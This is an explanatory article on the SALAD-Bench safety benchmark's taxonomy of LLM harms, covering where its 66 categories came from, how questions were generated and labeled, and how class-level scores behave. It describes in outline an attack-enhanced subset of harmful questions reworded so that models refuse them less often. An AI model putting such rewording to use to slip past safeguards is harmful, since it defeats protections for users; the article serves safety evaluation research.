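# The SALAD-Bench taxonomy of harms from large language models

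## What does the taxonomy contain, and where did its classes come from?

SALAD-Bench is a safety benchmark for large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs and a method for scoring a system's responses. In a safety benchmark, the inputs are mostly questions that a model should not help with, such as a request for working malware. The usual score is the safety rate, the share of the model's answers that a judge considers safe. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and four universities in Harbin, Beijing and Hong Kong, introduced the benchmark in *SALAD-Bench*. Its base set contains 21,318 plain harmful questions. The researchers also reworded some of these to make models less likely to refuse them, and kept 5,000 of the results as an attack-enhanced subset.

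Nobody can test for "harm" in general, so a benchmark's builders first need a list of specific harms. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, describe a directed evaluation as choosing a target, such as a particular risk, turning it into something observable, and measuring it. The list supplies the targets, so any harm missing from it goes untested. Li and colleagues wanted a long list for two reasons. They argue that most earlier benchmarks covered a narrow range of threats, often only toxic language or only bias. They also point out that a model with a good overall score can still do badly on one class of questions, and that this is visible only when each question belongs to a named class.

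### The tree

The SALAD-Bench taxonomy sorts harms into named classes at three levels. It has six *domains*, which are broad areas of harm. The domains are divided into 16 *tasks*, which are kinds of harm rather than jobs given to a model. The tasks are divided into 66 *categories*, the finest level. For example, a request for invented restaurant reviews would fall in the category Fake review generation, under the task Fraud or deceptive action in the domain Malicious Use.

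| Domain | Task | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Representation & Toxicity Harms | Toxic content | Insult; Hate speech; Terrorism; Child abuse; Violent content; Enjoying someone else's pain; Harass, threaten, or bully an individual |
| | Unfair representation | Gender stereotyping; Age stereotyping; Religious stereotyping; Racial and ethnic stereotyping; Location stereotyping; Disability stereotyping |
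| | Adult content | Pornography; Erotic chat; Sexual activity |
| Misinformation Harms | Erosion of trust in public information | Medical advice; Law advice; Illegal drugs and regulated/controlled substances; Common sense |
| | Propagating false beliefs | Science denialism; Historical revisionism; Radicalization |
| Information & Safety Harms | Dissemination of dangerous information | Government secrets; Fake news; Financial data leaks; Social media rumors |
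| | Privacy infringement | Leaking private information; Inferring personal information |
| Malicious Use | Security threats | Malware generation; Biological and chemical harms; Weapon generation and transportation; Cyber attack; Management of critical infrastructure |
| | Defamation | Group defamation; Defamation someone |
| | Fraud or deceptive action | Scams; Academic dishonesty; Fake review generation; Disinformation; Spam; Pseudo-pharmaceuticals; Financial fraud; Fake online content |
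| | Influence operations | Manipulation of public opinion; Campaign materials; Illegitimate surveillance |
| | Illegal activities | Theft; Drug-related crimes; Financial crimes; Violent crimes; Environmental crimes; Sexual offenses; Traffic and driving offenses; Illegal law advice |
| Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms | Persuasion and manipulation | Psychological manipulations; Self-harm |
| | Violation of personal property | Plagiarism; Copyright infringement; Mimicking writing style; Forge identity |
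| Socioeconomic Harms | Risky financial practices | Gambling; Multi-level marketing; Paypal lending |
| | Trade and compliance | Labor issues; Trade affairs |

The taxonomy has 66 categories, although Li and colleagues count 65 throughout an early version of the paper. In the final version they write 66, except in the caption of the table that contains the tree, which still has "sixty-five". The tree in the early version already has 66 rows, with the same names as in the final one. The question counts in those rows add up to 21,316, within two of the base set's total, so none of the rows is extra. Li and colleagues evidently miscounted at first, then corrected the text and overlooked the caption.

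The taxonomy's lower levels are defined in less detail. SALAD-Bench describes each domain in a sentence or two and most tasks in about one, though the sentence that should define the spread of false beliefs breaks off in the middle in both versions. For each category, the table gives only a name and a number of questions. When the researchers trained MD-Judge, the language model that judges whether an answer is safe, they wrote fuller rules with help from GPT-4 about what a model should not do and what it can do, but only for domains and tasks. A category's scope therefore depends a good deal on how one reads its name.

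### Misleading names and disputable places

The Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms domain has six categories. Two of them, Self-harm and Psychological manipulations, come close to what the name might suggest, which is people losing control of their own decisions. The other four are Mimicking writing style, Plagiarism, Copyright infringement and Forge identity, so a model may lose points in this domain for helping a student pass off someone else's essay.

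Three of the five categories in Socioeconomic Harms concern ways individuals lose money, though the name might suggest unemployment or inequality: gambling, lending, and multi-level marketing, a sales scheme in which members earn by recruiting others. The other two are Labor issues and Trade affairs. SALAD-Bench adds little to those names beyond calling the trade affairs "debatable", so Labor issues could cover anything from unpaid wages to forged work permits.

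Most of the Information & Safety Harms domain covers leaks of personal data, government secrets and financial records, so the word "safety" in its name is easy to misread. The domain also includes Fake news and Social media rumors, under the task Dissemination of dangerous information. Knowledge of biological and chemical weapons is under Malicious Use, though many people would consider it the main example of dangerous information.

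Some placements are open to dispute. The table lists Terrorism under toxic content, beside Insult and Hate speech, but in their appendix Li and colleagues mention terrorism among the illegal activities, which are in another domain. The table is the better guide to the data because it includes the question counts. The inconsistency is understandable, since a question can fit several categories. One sample question in the paper asks whether a vehicle could serve as a weapon of mass destruction and how an attacker would get the materials. It could go under Terrorism, Violent crimes, or Weapon generation and transportation, and the choice would change its domain.

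Drugs appear in two categories. Drug-related crimes falls under illegal activities, while Illegal drugs and regulated/controlled substances falls under Erosion of trust in public information, which is part of the misinformation domain. Questions about buying or making drugs have no obvious connection to public trust. The placement matters somewhat because the second category is the largest in the misinformation domain.

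Categories for false content are spread across three domains. Historical revisionism and Science denialism are under Misinformation Harms. Fake news and Social media rumors are under Information & Safety Harms. Disinformation and Fake online content are classed as kinds of fraud, which puts them under Malicious Use. SALAD-Bench states no rule for this division. It may be meant to separate mistaken belief from deliberate deceit, but fake news is usually deliberate and is not under Malicious Use. Several pairs of categories are also close to duplicates: Law advice and Illegal law advice, Financial fraud and Financial crimes, and Plagiarism and Academic dishonesty. The first and last pairs are each split between two domains.

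This matters for anyone who quotes a domain score as though the domain's name described its content, but not much for someone who reads results category by category.

### What came from Weidinger and colleagues

Many of these oddities come from earlier sources. Li and colleagues say their taxonomy was inspired by the work of Weidinger and colleagues and by the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. They do not describe how they combined these sources, but comparing the lists makes it fairly clear what they took from each.

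Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind merged earlier taxonomies into one list of generative AI risks so they could check which risks had tests. They claim no novelty for the list. It covers images, audio and video as well as text, and has six harm areas divided into 21 narrower risk areas.

| Harm area | Risk areas in Weidinger and colleagues | Tasks in SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Representation & Toxicity | Unfair representation; unfair capability distribution; toxic content | Unfair representation; toxic content; adult content |
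| Misinformation | Propagating misconceptions/false beliefs; erosion of trust in public information; pollution of information ecosystem | Propagating false beliefs; erosion of trust in public information |
| Information & Safety | Privacy infringement; dissemination of dangerous information | Privacy infringement; dissemination of dangerous information |
| Malicious Use | Influence operations; fraud; defamation; security threats | Influence operations; fraud or deceptive action; defamation; security threats; illegal activities |
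| Human Autonomy & Integrity | Violation of personal integrity; persuasion and manipulation; overreliance; misappropriation and exploitation | Violation of personal property; persuasion and manipulation |
| Socioeconomic (& Environmental) | Unfair distribution of benefits from model access; environmental damage; inequality and precarity; undermining of creative economies; exploitative data sourcing | Risky financial practices; trade and compliance |

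Five of the six domain names in Li and colleagues' taxonomy are identical to those in Weidinger and colleagues', and the sixth omits only the words "& Environmental". Eleven of the 16 tasks have the same or nearly the same names. The definitions are also similar, with synonyms replacing some of the original words. Weidinger and colleagues define privacy infringement as "leaking, generating, or correctly inferring" private information, while Li and colleagues define it as "unauthorized revelation, creation, or accurate deduction".

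However, the same definition can cover quite different content. Weidinger and colleagues define dangerous information as hazardous or sensitive material that could pose a security threat, and their example is how to create a new biohazard. Li and colleagues keep the security threat in their definition, but their examples are fake news and rumors.

The task with the puzzling name Violation of personal property changed in a similar way. The corresponding risk in the DeepMind list is violation of personal *integrity*, meaning the use of a person's identity or likeness without consent, as in a deepfake. Li and colleagues changed the last word of the name and kept the definition, but only one of their four categories, Forge identity, fits it. The other three, about copied style, text and works, seem to come from a separate DeepMind risk area, misappropriation and exploitation, which concerns the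 use of people's content without consent or fair payment. The standard case in that area is a developer who trains an image generator on an artist's work, whereas in a set of chatbot questions it becomes a user who asks the model to copy something.

Four tasks have no counterpart in the DeepMind list: Adult content, Illegal activities, Risky financial practices, and Trade and compliance. The DeepMind list also includes harms that Li and colleagues left out: overreliance (emotional or practical dependence on a model), poorer performance for some groups of users, and the filling of public sources with false or inaccurate material.

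The socioeconomic domain changed most. Weidinger and colleagues used it to cover the effects on society of building and running AI systems, such as carbon emissions, workers having to look at disturbing material to label it, lower pay for illustrators, and better job prospects for people with access to the technology. None of their five risk areas in this domain survives as a task or category. Li and colleagues give no reason, but the format of their test suggests one. Carbon emissions don't result from a user asking for them, and a chatbot can't prevent them by refusing a request. A benchmark of questions and answers tests what a system can produce. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish such tests from studies of how people interact with a system and studies of its effects on society at large, and they place effects on labor markets and the environment in the last group. The domain therefore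 needed new content based on requests a person might type.

### What came from OpenAI and Meta

The new content came largely from usage policies, which are developers' published lists of what people may not do with their models. Li and colleagues consulted OpenAI's and Meta's policies on 26 December 2023. The OpenAI policy in force that day was *Usage policies* (2023), dated 15 February; the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists no further revision until 10 January 2024. A table in the October paper *Shadow Alignment* (2023) reproduces many of the prohibitions.

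One of OpenAI's entries was "fraudulent or deceptive activity", with eight examples: scams, coordinated inauthentic behavior, plagiarism, academic dishonesty, astroturfing (fake grassroots support or fake reviews), disinformation, spam and pseudo-pharmaceuticals. Six of the eight categories under Fraud or deceptive action match these examples, in the same order. Disinformation counts as fraud in SALAD-Bench because Li and colleagues followed OpenAI here rather than Weidinger and colleagues, who had put disinformation campaigns under influence operations. Plagiarism and academic dishonesty, which are next to each other in OpenAI's list, ended up in different domains because Li and colleagues moved only one of them. The three adult content categories also have close matches in OpenAI's entry on adult material, which names sexual activity, erotic chat and pornography.

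The category about illegal drugs comes from a different source, Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which sets the rules for using Meta's Llama 2 models. The category's long name matches an item in that policy word for word, including the slash. Meta lists the item among activities that carry a risk of death or bodily harm, next to weapons and self-harm. SALAD-Bench has no domain for physical danger, which may be why the category is under misinformation, although it could also have been merged with Drug-related crimes. Critical infrastructure, defamation and impersonation are also on Meta's list and have counterparts among the categories. For other items, such as spam and fake reviews, the two policies overlap, so the source could be either.

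The categories Law advice and Medical advice probably came from company policies in a similar way. OpenAI prohibited tailored legal advice without review by a qualified person, and diagnosis or treatment of serious medical conditions. Meta prohibited the unlicensed practice of law and medicine. Both policies restricted who could give advice, even if the advice was true. Li and colleagues put these categories under Erosion of trust in public information, a heading that Weidinger and colleagues had illustrated with courts dismissing genuine video evidence as synthetic.

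Risky financial practices shows most closely how the authors worked. As the table in *Shadow Alignment* has it, OpenAI prohibited activity with a high risk of economic harm and named four kinds:

- multi-level marketing
- gambling
- payday lending
- automated decisions on who is eligible for credit, jobs, education or public assistance

One SALAD-Bench task contains three categories: Multi-level marketing, Gambling and "Paypal lending". The last is probably a copying error for "payday lending", which means making small, expensive loans that borrowers repay out of their next wage. PayPal is an online payments company, and no other company's name appears among the 66 categories. The other two categories in the task are also both on OpenAI's short list. The phrase appears again in the appendix, as "PayPal lending" in the final version, which suggests either that nobody noticed the error or that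 the wording was intentional.

The slip could have affected the questions themselves. Li and colleagues generated 15,433 of their questions with a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, using a prompt that included the exact name of the category. If that name was "Paypal lending", the model would have written about PayPal, and the benchmark would contain few questions about payday loans, the practice that OpenAI had singled out as harmful. Checking the questions in the released data would show whether this happened.

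The SALAD-Bench taxonomy draws on OpenAI's list of prohibited uses as it stood fifteen days before OpenAI replaced it. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes the replacement as three separate sets of prohibitions. The version in force since 20 November 2026 no longer lists multi-level marketing or payday lending. It still prohibits gambling for real money, academic dishonesty and spam, but the only sexual content it lists is sexual violence, non-consensual intimate material, and sexual content that involves or reaches minors. It no longer lists pornography or erotic chat between a model and an adult, which are two of the three adult content categories in SALAD-Bench.

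## How were questions sorted, and what do scores by class show?

Li and colleagues filled the 66 categories in two ways. They started from a category's name for the 15,433 questions that GPT-3.5 generated, which make up 72% of the base set. They took the other 5,885 from eight public datasets and then looked for a category to put each one in. Two collections from the AI company Anthropic, HH-harmless and HH-red-team, supplied 4,843 of these, while the smallest source, GPTFuzzer, supplied 42.

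### Questions written for a category

Models with ordinary safety training tend to refuse to write harmful questions, so the researchers trained GPT-3.5 further, or fine-tuned it, on about 500 harmful questions and answers. They then prompted it for "diverse and detailed questions" about the harmful side of a named category. They wanted questions about methods and tools, and ruled out questions about causes.

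GPT-3.5 wrote each of these questions for a category chosen in advance, which made labeling easy, since a question written for Theft goes under Theft. But it also means that a category contains whatever GPT-3.5 generated for its name. Labor issues has no definition, so its questions determine what it covers. Overlapping names, such as Plagiarism and Academic dishonesty, could also produce much the same questions in different domains.

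The emphasis on methods and tools suits crimes better than it suits some other classes. Stealing a car or writing malware involves obvious methods, but it is less clear what the tools of Common sense or Insult would be. A model can also do harm in those classes without giving instructions, for example by stating a falsehood or insulting the user.

### Filtering and labeling

The researchers next removed duplicates and harmless questions. To find duplicates, they used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns each question into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and searched for vectors that were close together. This catches paraphrases as well as exact copies. To find harmless questions, they scored each question for harmfulness with a reward model, which is a model trained to score text, and kept the questions that scored above a threshold.

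Li and colleagues list this reliance on algorithms instead of intensive human work as one of the benchmark's limitations. The filter may also have affected some classes more than others. A question about making a bomb looks harmful, but the harm in a question about import rules depends on context, so the filter could have removed more questions of the second kind. That might be one reason why the Trade affairs category is so small.

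The public questions still needed categories. After comparing several models on a small set of questions that people had labeled, the researchers chose Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and TuluV2-dpo-70B. Each model received the list of categories and some worked examples, one of which assigns a question about illegally dumping toxic chemicals to Environmental crimes. The model had to explain its reasoning briefly and then name a category. A label counted only if all three models agreed. (The main text describes this step for public questions only, though one could read an appendix as extending it to the generated ones.)

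Requiring unanimity protects against one model's odd mistakes but less well against shared ones, and two of the three models come from the same company, Mistral AI. Questions on which the models disagreed had no label and presumably dropped out, though they would best test the boundaries between classes. A public question that fits several categories, like the one about using a vehicle as a weapon, would remain only if all three models happened to pick the same one. The public part of the base set therefore consists mostly of clear cases, and the taxonomy probably looks easier to apply there than it would be on the messages people actually send to chatbots.

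*ReasoningShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unsafe content in the reasoning that models write before they answer, regroups the SALAD-Bench classes. Its Violence class combines Terrorism and Violent content from Representation & Toxicity Harms, Violent crimes from Malicious Use, and Self-harm from Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms. Another class combines Fake news and Social media rumors with the task Fraud or deceptive action, which brings together some of the false content that SALAD-Bench spreads across domains.

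### The human check

Four SALAD-Bench authors checked a random sample of 458 questions, which kept the proportions of the categories and included at least one question from each. Working from a shared spreadsheet of the questions and their assigned categories, they recorded whether each question was unsafe and whether its category was accurate, then met to settle their disagreements. They accepted the category for 94.3% of the questions and judged 96.7% to be unsafe. If the sample is typical, about 1,200 questions in the base set are in the wrong category and about 700 are harmless.

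The 94.3% figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points as an estimate for the whole base set. The greater worry is that the annotators were checking their own benchmark and saw each label before judging it. Accepting a label is easier than choosing one of 66 without help. An annotator who sees a question about a bought essay labeled Plagiarism will probably accept that label, and would probably have accepted Academic dishonesty too.

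It is also unclear what the figure measures. In the main text, Li and colleagues say 94.3% is the agreement between people and the three labeling models, and they mention three annotators instead of four. But the sample in the appendix comes from the whole base set, most of which GPT-3.5 wrote for given categories, so it can't show how well the three models did on their own.

The sample used in the check was too small to show much about individual categories. Its 458 questions average about seven for each of the 66 categories, and because the sample followed the proportions of the base set, Trade affairs would have had about two and Theft about 21. If one label in five were wrong in a category, a sample of seven would still contain no errors about 21% of the time.

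### Uneven classes and the overall score

At least ten categories have fewer than 200 questions in Li and colleagues' table of counts, although they write that every category has at least that many. These include Trade affairs with 86 questions, Labor issues with 114, Government secrets with 140 and "Paypal lending" with 160. Theft, the largest category, has 964.

Scores are less precise in categories with fewer questions. If a model answers 90% of the questions in a category safely, the margin of error is about two percentage points for Theft and about six for Trade affairs. A five-point gap between two models on Trade affairs could easily be due to chance.

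The sizes matter in a different way for the overall safety rate, which counts every question equally. Each domain therefore affects the result in proportion to its share of the questions:

overall safety rate = sum over the six domains of (share of questions × safety rate in the domain)

The table lists these shares and the highest overall score a model can get if it fails every question in one domain and answers all the others safely.

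| Domain | Categories | Share of questions | Best overall score if the model fails the whole domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Use | 26 | 41% | 59% |
| Representation & Toxicity Harms | 16 | roughly 30% | roughly 70% |
| Misinformation Harms | 7 | roughly 10% | roughly 90% |
| Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms | 6 | 8% | 92% |
| Information & Safety Harms | 6 | 7% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic Harms | 5 | 4% | 96% |

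A model could give an unsafe answer to all 851 socioeconomic questions and still score 96%, more than GPT-4 scored in 2024. This supports the paper's argument for reporting results by class. The same model would score 83% if each domain counted equally and 92% if each category did.

The benchmark's design gives no reason to prefer the existing class weights, which mostly follow the number of categories in each class. Malicious Use has 39% of the categories and 41% of the questions. It has so many categories partly because OpenAI's usage policy happened to give eight examples of fraud. The weights therefore reflect the length of the source lists and aren't adjusted for how severe or common each harm is. A later benchmark, SORRY-Bench, avoids part of this problem by giving its classes equal numbers of questions.

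### Do finer classes help a judge?

A safety rate also depends on the judge. MD-Judge reads a question, a model's answer and a description of the taxonomy, and estimates the probability that the answer is unsafe. Li and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-v0.1, a small open model. They acknowledge that the benchmark's results are only as precise as MD-Judge. They trained one version with descriptions of the six domains and another with descriptions of the 16 tasks, so the two can be compared to see whether a finer taxonomy helps.

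They compare the versions by F1, a score that combines two measures. Precision is the share of the answers flagged as unsafe that really are unsafe. Recall is the share of the unsafe answers that the judge flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. On a test set of ordinary SALAD-Bench questions, the version of the judge with task descriptions had a precision of 0.783, a recall of 0.857 and an F1 of 0.818. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot, its precision was 0.729, its recall 0.577 and its F1 0.644. Accuracy alone would hide the low recall because most ToxicChat examples are safe. The judge was right about 95% of all the examples but missed 42% of the unsafe ones.

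| Test set | F1 with domain descriptions | F1 with task descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench, base questions | 0.846 | 0.818 |
| SALAD-Bench, attack-enhanced questions | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| ToxicChat | 0.540 | 0.644 |
| BeaverTails | 0.873 | 0.866 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.867 | 0.864 |

The domain version did slightly better on three of the five sets, but the researchers chose the task version because it did much better on ToxicChat. However, MD-Judge's training data included the training portion of ToxicChat, so ToxicChat is not an entirely independent test.

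Other starting models gave different results. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, task descriptions raised scores on all five sets, though most of the three smallest gains were under 0.01. With Llama-2-7B, they lowered scores on four of the five. The authors suggest that the longer descriptions did not fit in the amount of text Llama 2 can process at once. They also gave both sets of descriptions to LlamaGuard, Meta's guard model, which labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. On the base questions, its F1 rose from 0.585 with its own policy to 0.606 with domains and 0.628 with tasks, but on SafeRLHF it did best with its own policy.

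Finer classes may therefore help a judge, but the evidence is mixed, and with only one score for each combination, a real gain is hard to tell from chance variation between training runs. The comparison also goes no finer than the 16 tasks, because the researchers left the 66 categories out of the prompt to keep it short.

For the scores by class, MD-Judge only decides whether an answer is safe, and the class comes from the question's label. If a model responds to a question about theft with a racist remark, the unsafe answer lowers its score for Theft. The researchers report MD-Judge's F1 by test set and not by class, so a low score in one category could mean either that the tested model is weak there or that the judge is too strict.

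### Results from 2024

The published scores by class are for models from 2023 and early 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Four of these models were available only through their developers' services.

| Model | Safety rate, base set | Safety rate, attack-enhanced subset | Hardest domain in the attack-enhanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 99.77% | 88.02% | Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms |
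| GPT-4 | 93.49% | 80.28% | Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.62% | 73.38% | Socioeconomic Harms |
| Gemini Pro | 88.32% | 19.98% | Malicious Use |

On the base set, Claude 2's weakest domain was Socioeconomic Harms and GPT-4's was Representation & Toxicity Harms. Such a ranking can mean little for a very safe model. Claude 2 answered safely 99.77% of the time, which leaves about 49 unsafe answers, fewer than one per category on average, and some of those may be the judge's mistakes. A handful of different answers could have made another domain its weakest.

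Across the 24 models that Li and colleagues compare by class, Information & Safety Harms was generally the easiest domain in the base set, while Malicious Use and Socioeconomic Harms were harder. In the attack-enhanced subset, Information & Safety Harms became one of the two hardest domains, together with Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms. Financial data leaks were a particular weakness. For GPT-4 and Claude 2, however, Information & Safety Harms remained one of the easier domains.

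The data don't establish that rewording works especially well on questions about private or secret information, because the base set and the attack-enhanced subset contain different selections of questions. To build the subset, the researchers removed most of the plain questions that models commonly refused. They reworded about 4,000 of the rest in many ways, which gave about 240,000 candidates, and kept the 5,000 that drew unsafe answers from the most models. If models refuse most of a domain's questions, the domain can look easy in the base set but hard in the subset, which includes only the exceptions. A fair test would compare each reworded question with its original.

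The selection also lowers the scores in general, because questions were chosen for the subset because models had failed them. Gemini Pro's 20% therefore does not estimate how often it would have failed on reworded questions in general. The researchers used their own evaluator to decide which answers were unsafe, so questions that tend to cause false alarms were also more likely to be selected.

At the lower levels of the taxonomy, Adult content was the task with notably low safety rates in the base set, and Pornography and Erotic chat were among the weakest categories. Unfair representation generally had high rates. The low scores for adult content may partly reflect a difference in policy. A developer that allows erotic writing for adults, as OpenAI's current usage policy appears to, would lose points for behavior it intends.

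### Newer results

Few results from 2025 or 2026 are broken down by SALAD-Bench class. For scores by domain, Li and colleagues' project page directs readers to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Their organization there, OpenSafetyLab, has a leaderboard for these scores, but it dates from March 2024 and is inactive. Researchers still run the benchmark, but mostly for other purposes. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), a study of small language models, uses the attack-enhanced subset and a smaller SALAD-Bench set of 200 questions, along with several other tests. It gives the number of categories as sixty.

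In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) report overall scores from the largest recent run. They put all 21,318 questions to 26 small models, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and used MD-Judge to score the answers. MD-Judge normally sorts answers into safe and unsafe. To compare SALAD-Bench with benchmarks that use three grades, the researchers used MD-Judge's probabilities to add a middle group of ambiguous answers, with cutoffs set separately for each model.

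Ambiguous answers were common across the benchmarks Shaik and colleagues studied, and the ranking of models changed substantially depending on how the researchers counted these answers. They attribute this to a confusion of safety with ability. A weak model may respond to a harmful question with nonsense or something irrelevant, which does no harm but doesn't show that the model would refuse.

In the 2024 results, the smallest of the six Qwen1.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, had the highest safety rate on the attack-enhanced subset, at 23%, compared with 11% for the largest. This may be because the smallest model couldn't follow many of the reworded questions. Lack of ability could also distort comparisons between classes. Writing working malware takes more skill than writing an insult, so a weak model could appear safer under Malware generation than under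 Insult without being more likely to refuse.

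## How does it compare with other safety taxonomies?

Four other lists of harms make useful comparisons with SALAD-Bench. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) is its closest forerunner, with 939 questions sorted into three levels of classes. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) presents AIR 2024, a taxonomy compiled from government and company rules on AI. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models refuse unsafe instructions, with the same number of instructions on every topic. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has the shortest list, with 12 hazards. That list grew out of an earlier MLCommons one, which drew on expert interviews, published research, existing test sets, policy papers and industry guidelines, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and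 colleagues, 2025).

| Scheme | Source of the classes | Levels and size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | A 2023 research taxonomy; OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies | 3 levels (6, 16 and 66 classes); 21,318 plain questions | Comparing the safety of models class by class |
| Do-Not-Answer | A 2021 research taxonomy | 3 levels (5, 12 and 60 classes); 939 questions | Testing models' safeguards at low cost |
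| AIR 2024 | 8 government policies and 16 company policies | 4 levels (4, 16, 45 and 314 classes) | A common vocabulary for laws, policies and tests |
| SORRY-Bench | Unsafe topics compiled with human review | 44 topics; 440 instructions | Measuring refusals evenly across topics |
| AILuminate | An earlier MLCommons list | 12 hazards | Testing general-purpose chatbots |

### Relatives and rivals

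SALAD-Bench is closely related to Do-Not-Answer. Li and colleagues compare SALAD-Bench with ten earlier benchmarks, and only Do-Not-Answer has more than one level of classes among those ten. They took 189 questions from Do-Not-Answer for their base set. Both taxonomies draw on work led by Laura Weidinger, SALAD-Bench on the 2023 list and Do-Not-Answer on a 2021 list with six risk areas.

Wang and colleagues kept five of those six areas. They dropped the sixth, on automation, access and environmental harms, because they assumed that text-only models could not operate other software. Li and colleagues faced a similar problem with the socioeconomic domain, but they kept the heading and replaced what was under it.

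Do-Not-Answer also has an area that SALAD-Bench lacks, called Human–chatbot Interaction Harms. Its 117 questions cover users who are in a mental health crisis, rely on the chatbot too much, or treat it as a person. SALAD-Bench has a category for self-harm but nothing for emotional dependence. The question-and-answer format can't explain this gap, since Do-Not-Answer uses it too.

A refusal is often not the best answer to such questions. Wang and colleagues also accept answers that correct a user's false assumption or give general advice with suitable warnings. The models they tested varied their answers by type of harm. Claude's answers averaged 16 words for questions that sought help with something illegal, and 288 for questions on matters such as medicine or law, where misinformation can cause material harm. Questions in SALAD-Bench's Law advice and Medical advice categories need the same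 kind of care, but a safety rate doesn't show whether a model gave a useful warning or just declined.

AIR 2024 shares two sources with SALAD-Bench, OpenAI's 2023 usage policy and Meta's policy for Llama 2, but Zeng and colleagues built it very differently. They went line by line through eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They noted each risk that a policy named, merged those that differed only in wording, and grouped the resulting 314 risks into broader and broader classes. They used no language models for this, to avoid errors from invented text. Each of the 314 risks can therefore be traced to a rule in one of these policies, whereas Li and colleagues don't say which source each of their categories came from.

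AIR 2024 and SALAD-Bench sometimes put the same rule under different headings. AIR 2024 puts advice in heavily regulated fields such as law and medicine under Operational Misuses, next to automated decision-making, while SALAD-Bench puts it under misinformation. The AIR 2024 heading seems the better fit for rules about who may give advice.

### One request in five schemes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for ten glowing reviews of a restaurant they have never visited. SALAD-Bench has a category for this, Fake review generation, with 292 questions. In Do-Not-Answer, the request best fits a class about making disinformation campaigns cheaper, which also covers spam and has 40 questions. AIR 2024 would put it under Societal Risks, in a third-level class for either fraud or misinformation. The fourth level may well be more specific, since OpenAI's 2023 policy mentioned fake reviews. In SORRY-Bench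 the request probably belongs with fraud, and in AILuminate with nonviolent crimes, a broad hazard category that also includes theft and drug dealing.

The finer class helps a developer see which behavior to fix. A model might write fake reviews readily but refuse to write political propaganda. SALAD-Bench would score these separately, while a class that covers all disinformation would give one middling score. The 292 questions also make the result fairly precise, with a margin of error of about three percentage points for a model that answers 90% of them safely.

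Finer classes also create more boundaries where labelers can disagree. Suppose a user asks for bad reviews of a rival restaurant that include an invented case of food poisoning. These are fake reviews, but they are also defamation, disinformation and fake online content, and SALAD-Bench has a category for each. The labeler's choice determines which category's score the model's answer affects, even though the answer itself is the same.

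Long lists can also give small harms a lot of weight. SALAD-Bench has 292 questions about fake reviews and 201 about biological and chemical harms. The overall safety rate counts every question equally, so fake reviews count for more in it. A developer can allow for this by looking at the results for each category.

### Coverage and balance

*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) takes the classes for its safety test from AIR 2024. Zeng and colleagues also used the 45 classes at the taxonomy's third level as a checklist to compare company policies. The policies of DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each cover more than 70% of these classes, counting a brief mention as half.

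SALAD-Bench has no category for automated decision-making, which is a third-level class in AIR 2024. OpenAI's 2023 policy restricted such decisions, but Li and colleagues left them out when they made categories from the other items in the same policy entry.

Zeng and colleagues warn that wider coverage is not always good. They give the example of risks that Chinese regulators press companies to avoid, such as "subverting state power" and "undermining national unity", and call this censorship. A benchmark that included these categories would score higher on coverage but might reward models for refusing political criticism. SALAD-Bench comes from a laboratory in Shanghai but has no such categories, probably because it was based on lists from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta.

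Any count of coverage favors the taxonomy whose categories are being counted. A test based on AIR 2024 will almost certainly cover AIR 2024's classes, and SALAD-Bench would come first in a count based on its own 66 categories.

Xie and colleagues criticize the balance of existing tests, which have too many questions on some topics and too few on others. Across the ten earlier datasets they examined, instructions about self-harm were less than a third as common as instructions about fraud. In SALAD-Bench, the answer depends on which level one looks at:

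- Self-harm has 388 questions, more than either Scams (349) or Financial fraud (367).
- The whole task Fraud or deceptive action has 2,439 questions, more than six times as many as Self-harm.

SALAD-Bench divides fraud into eight categories but leaves self-harm as one, so its treatment of the two subjects looks badly unbalanced, even though it looks balanced when individual categories are compared.

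SORRY-Bench has ten instructions for each of its 44 topics, so every topic counts equally. But a subject that it splits into four topics counts four times as much as one it keeps as a single topic. Having only ten instructions per topic also makes the scores less precise. One changed answer moves a topic's score by ten percentage points, compared with just over one point in Trade affairs, SALAD-Bench's smallest category.

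### Harms on record

A list of harms can also be compared with harm that has happened. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues studied 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, from two databases that people review by hand. They started from the harms listed by Weidinger and colleagues and another group, and revised the list as they read, ending with 41 kinds of harm. They assigned each incident up to two harms. The table shows the ten most frequent harms beside the SALAD-Bench classes that seem closest.

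| Recorded harm | Incidents | Closest SALAD-Bench classes | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation or identity theft | 108 | Forge identity | 320 |
| Political manipulation or interference | 95 | Manipulation of public opinion; Campaign materials | 435 |
| Loss of intellectual property, copyright or personality rights | 69 | Copyright infringement; Plagiarism; Mimicking writing style | 757 |
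| Spread of misconceptions or false beliefs | 68 | Historical revisionism; Science denialism; Radicalization | 714 |
| Loss of confidence or trust | 58 | None | None |
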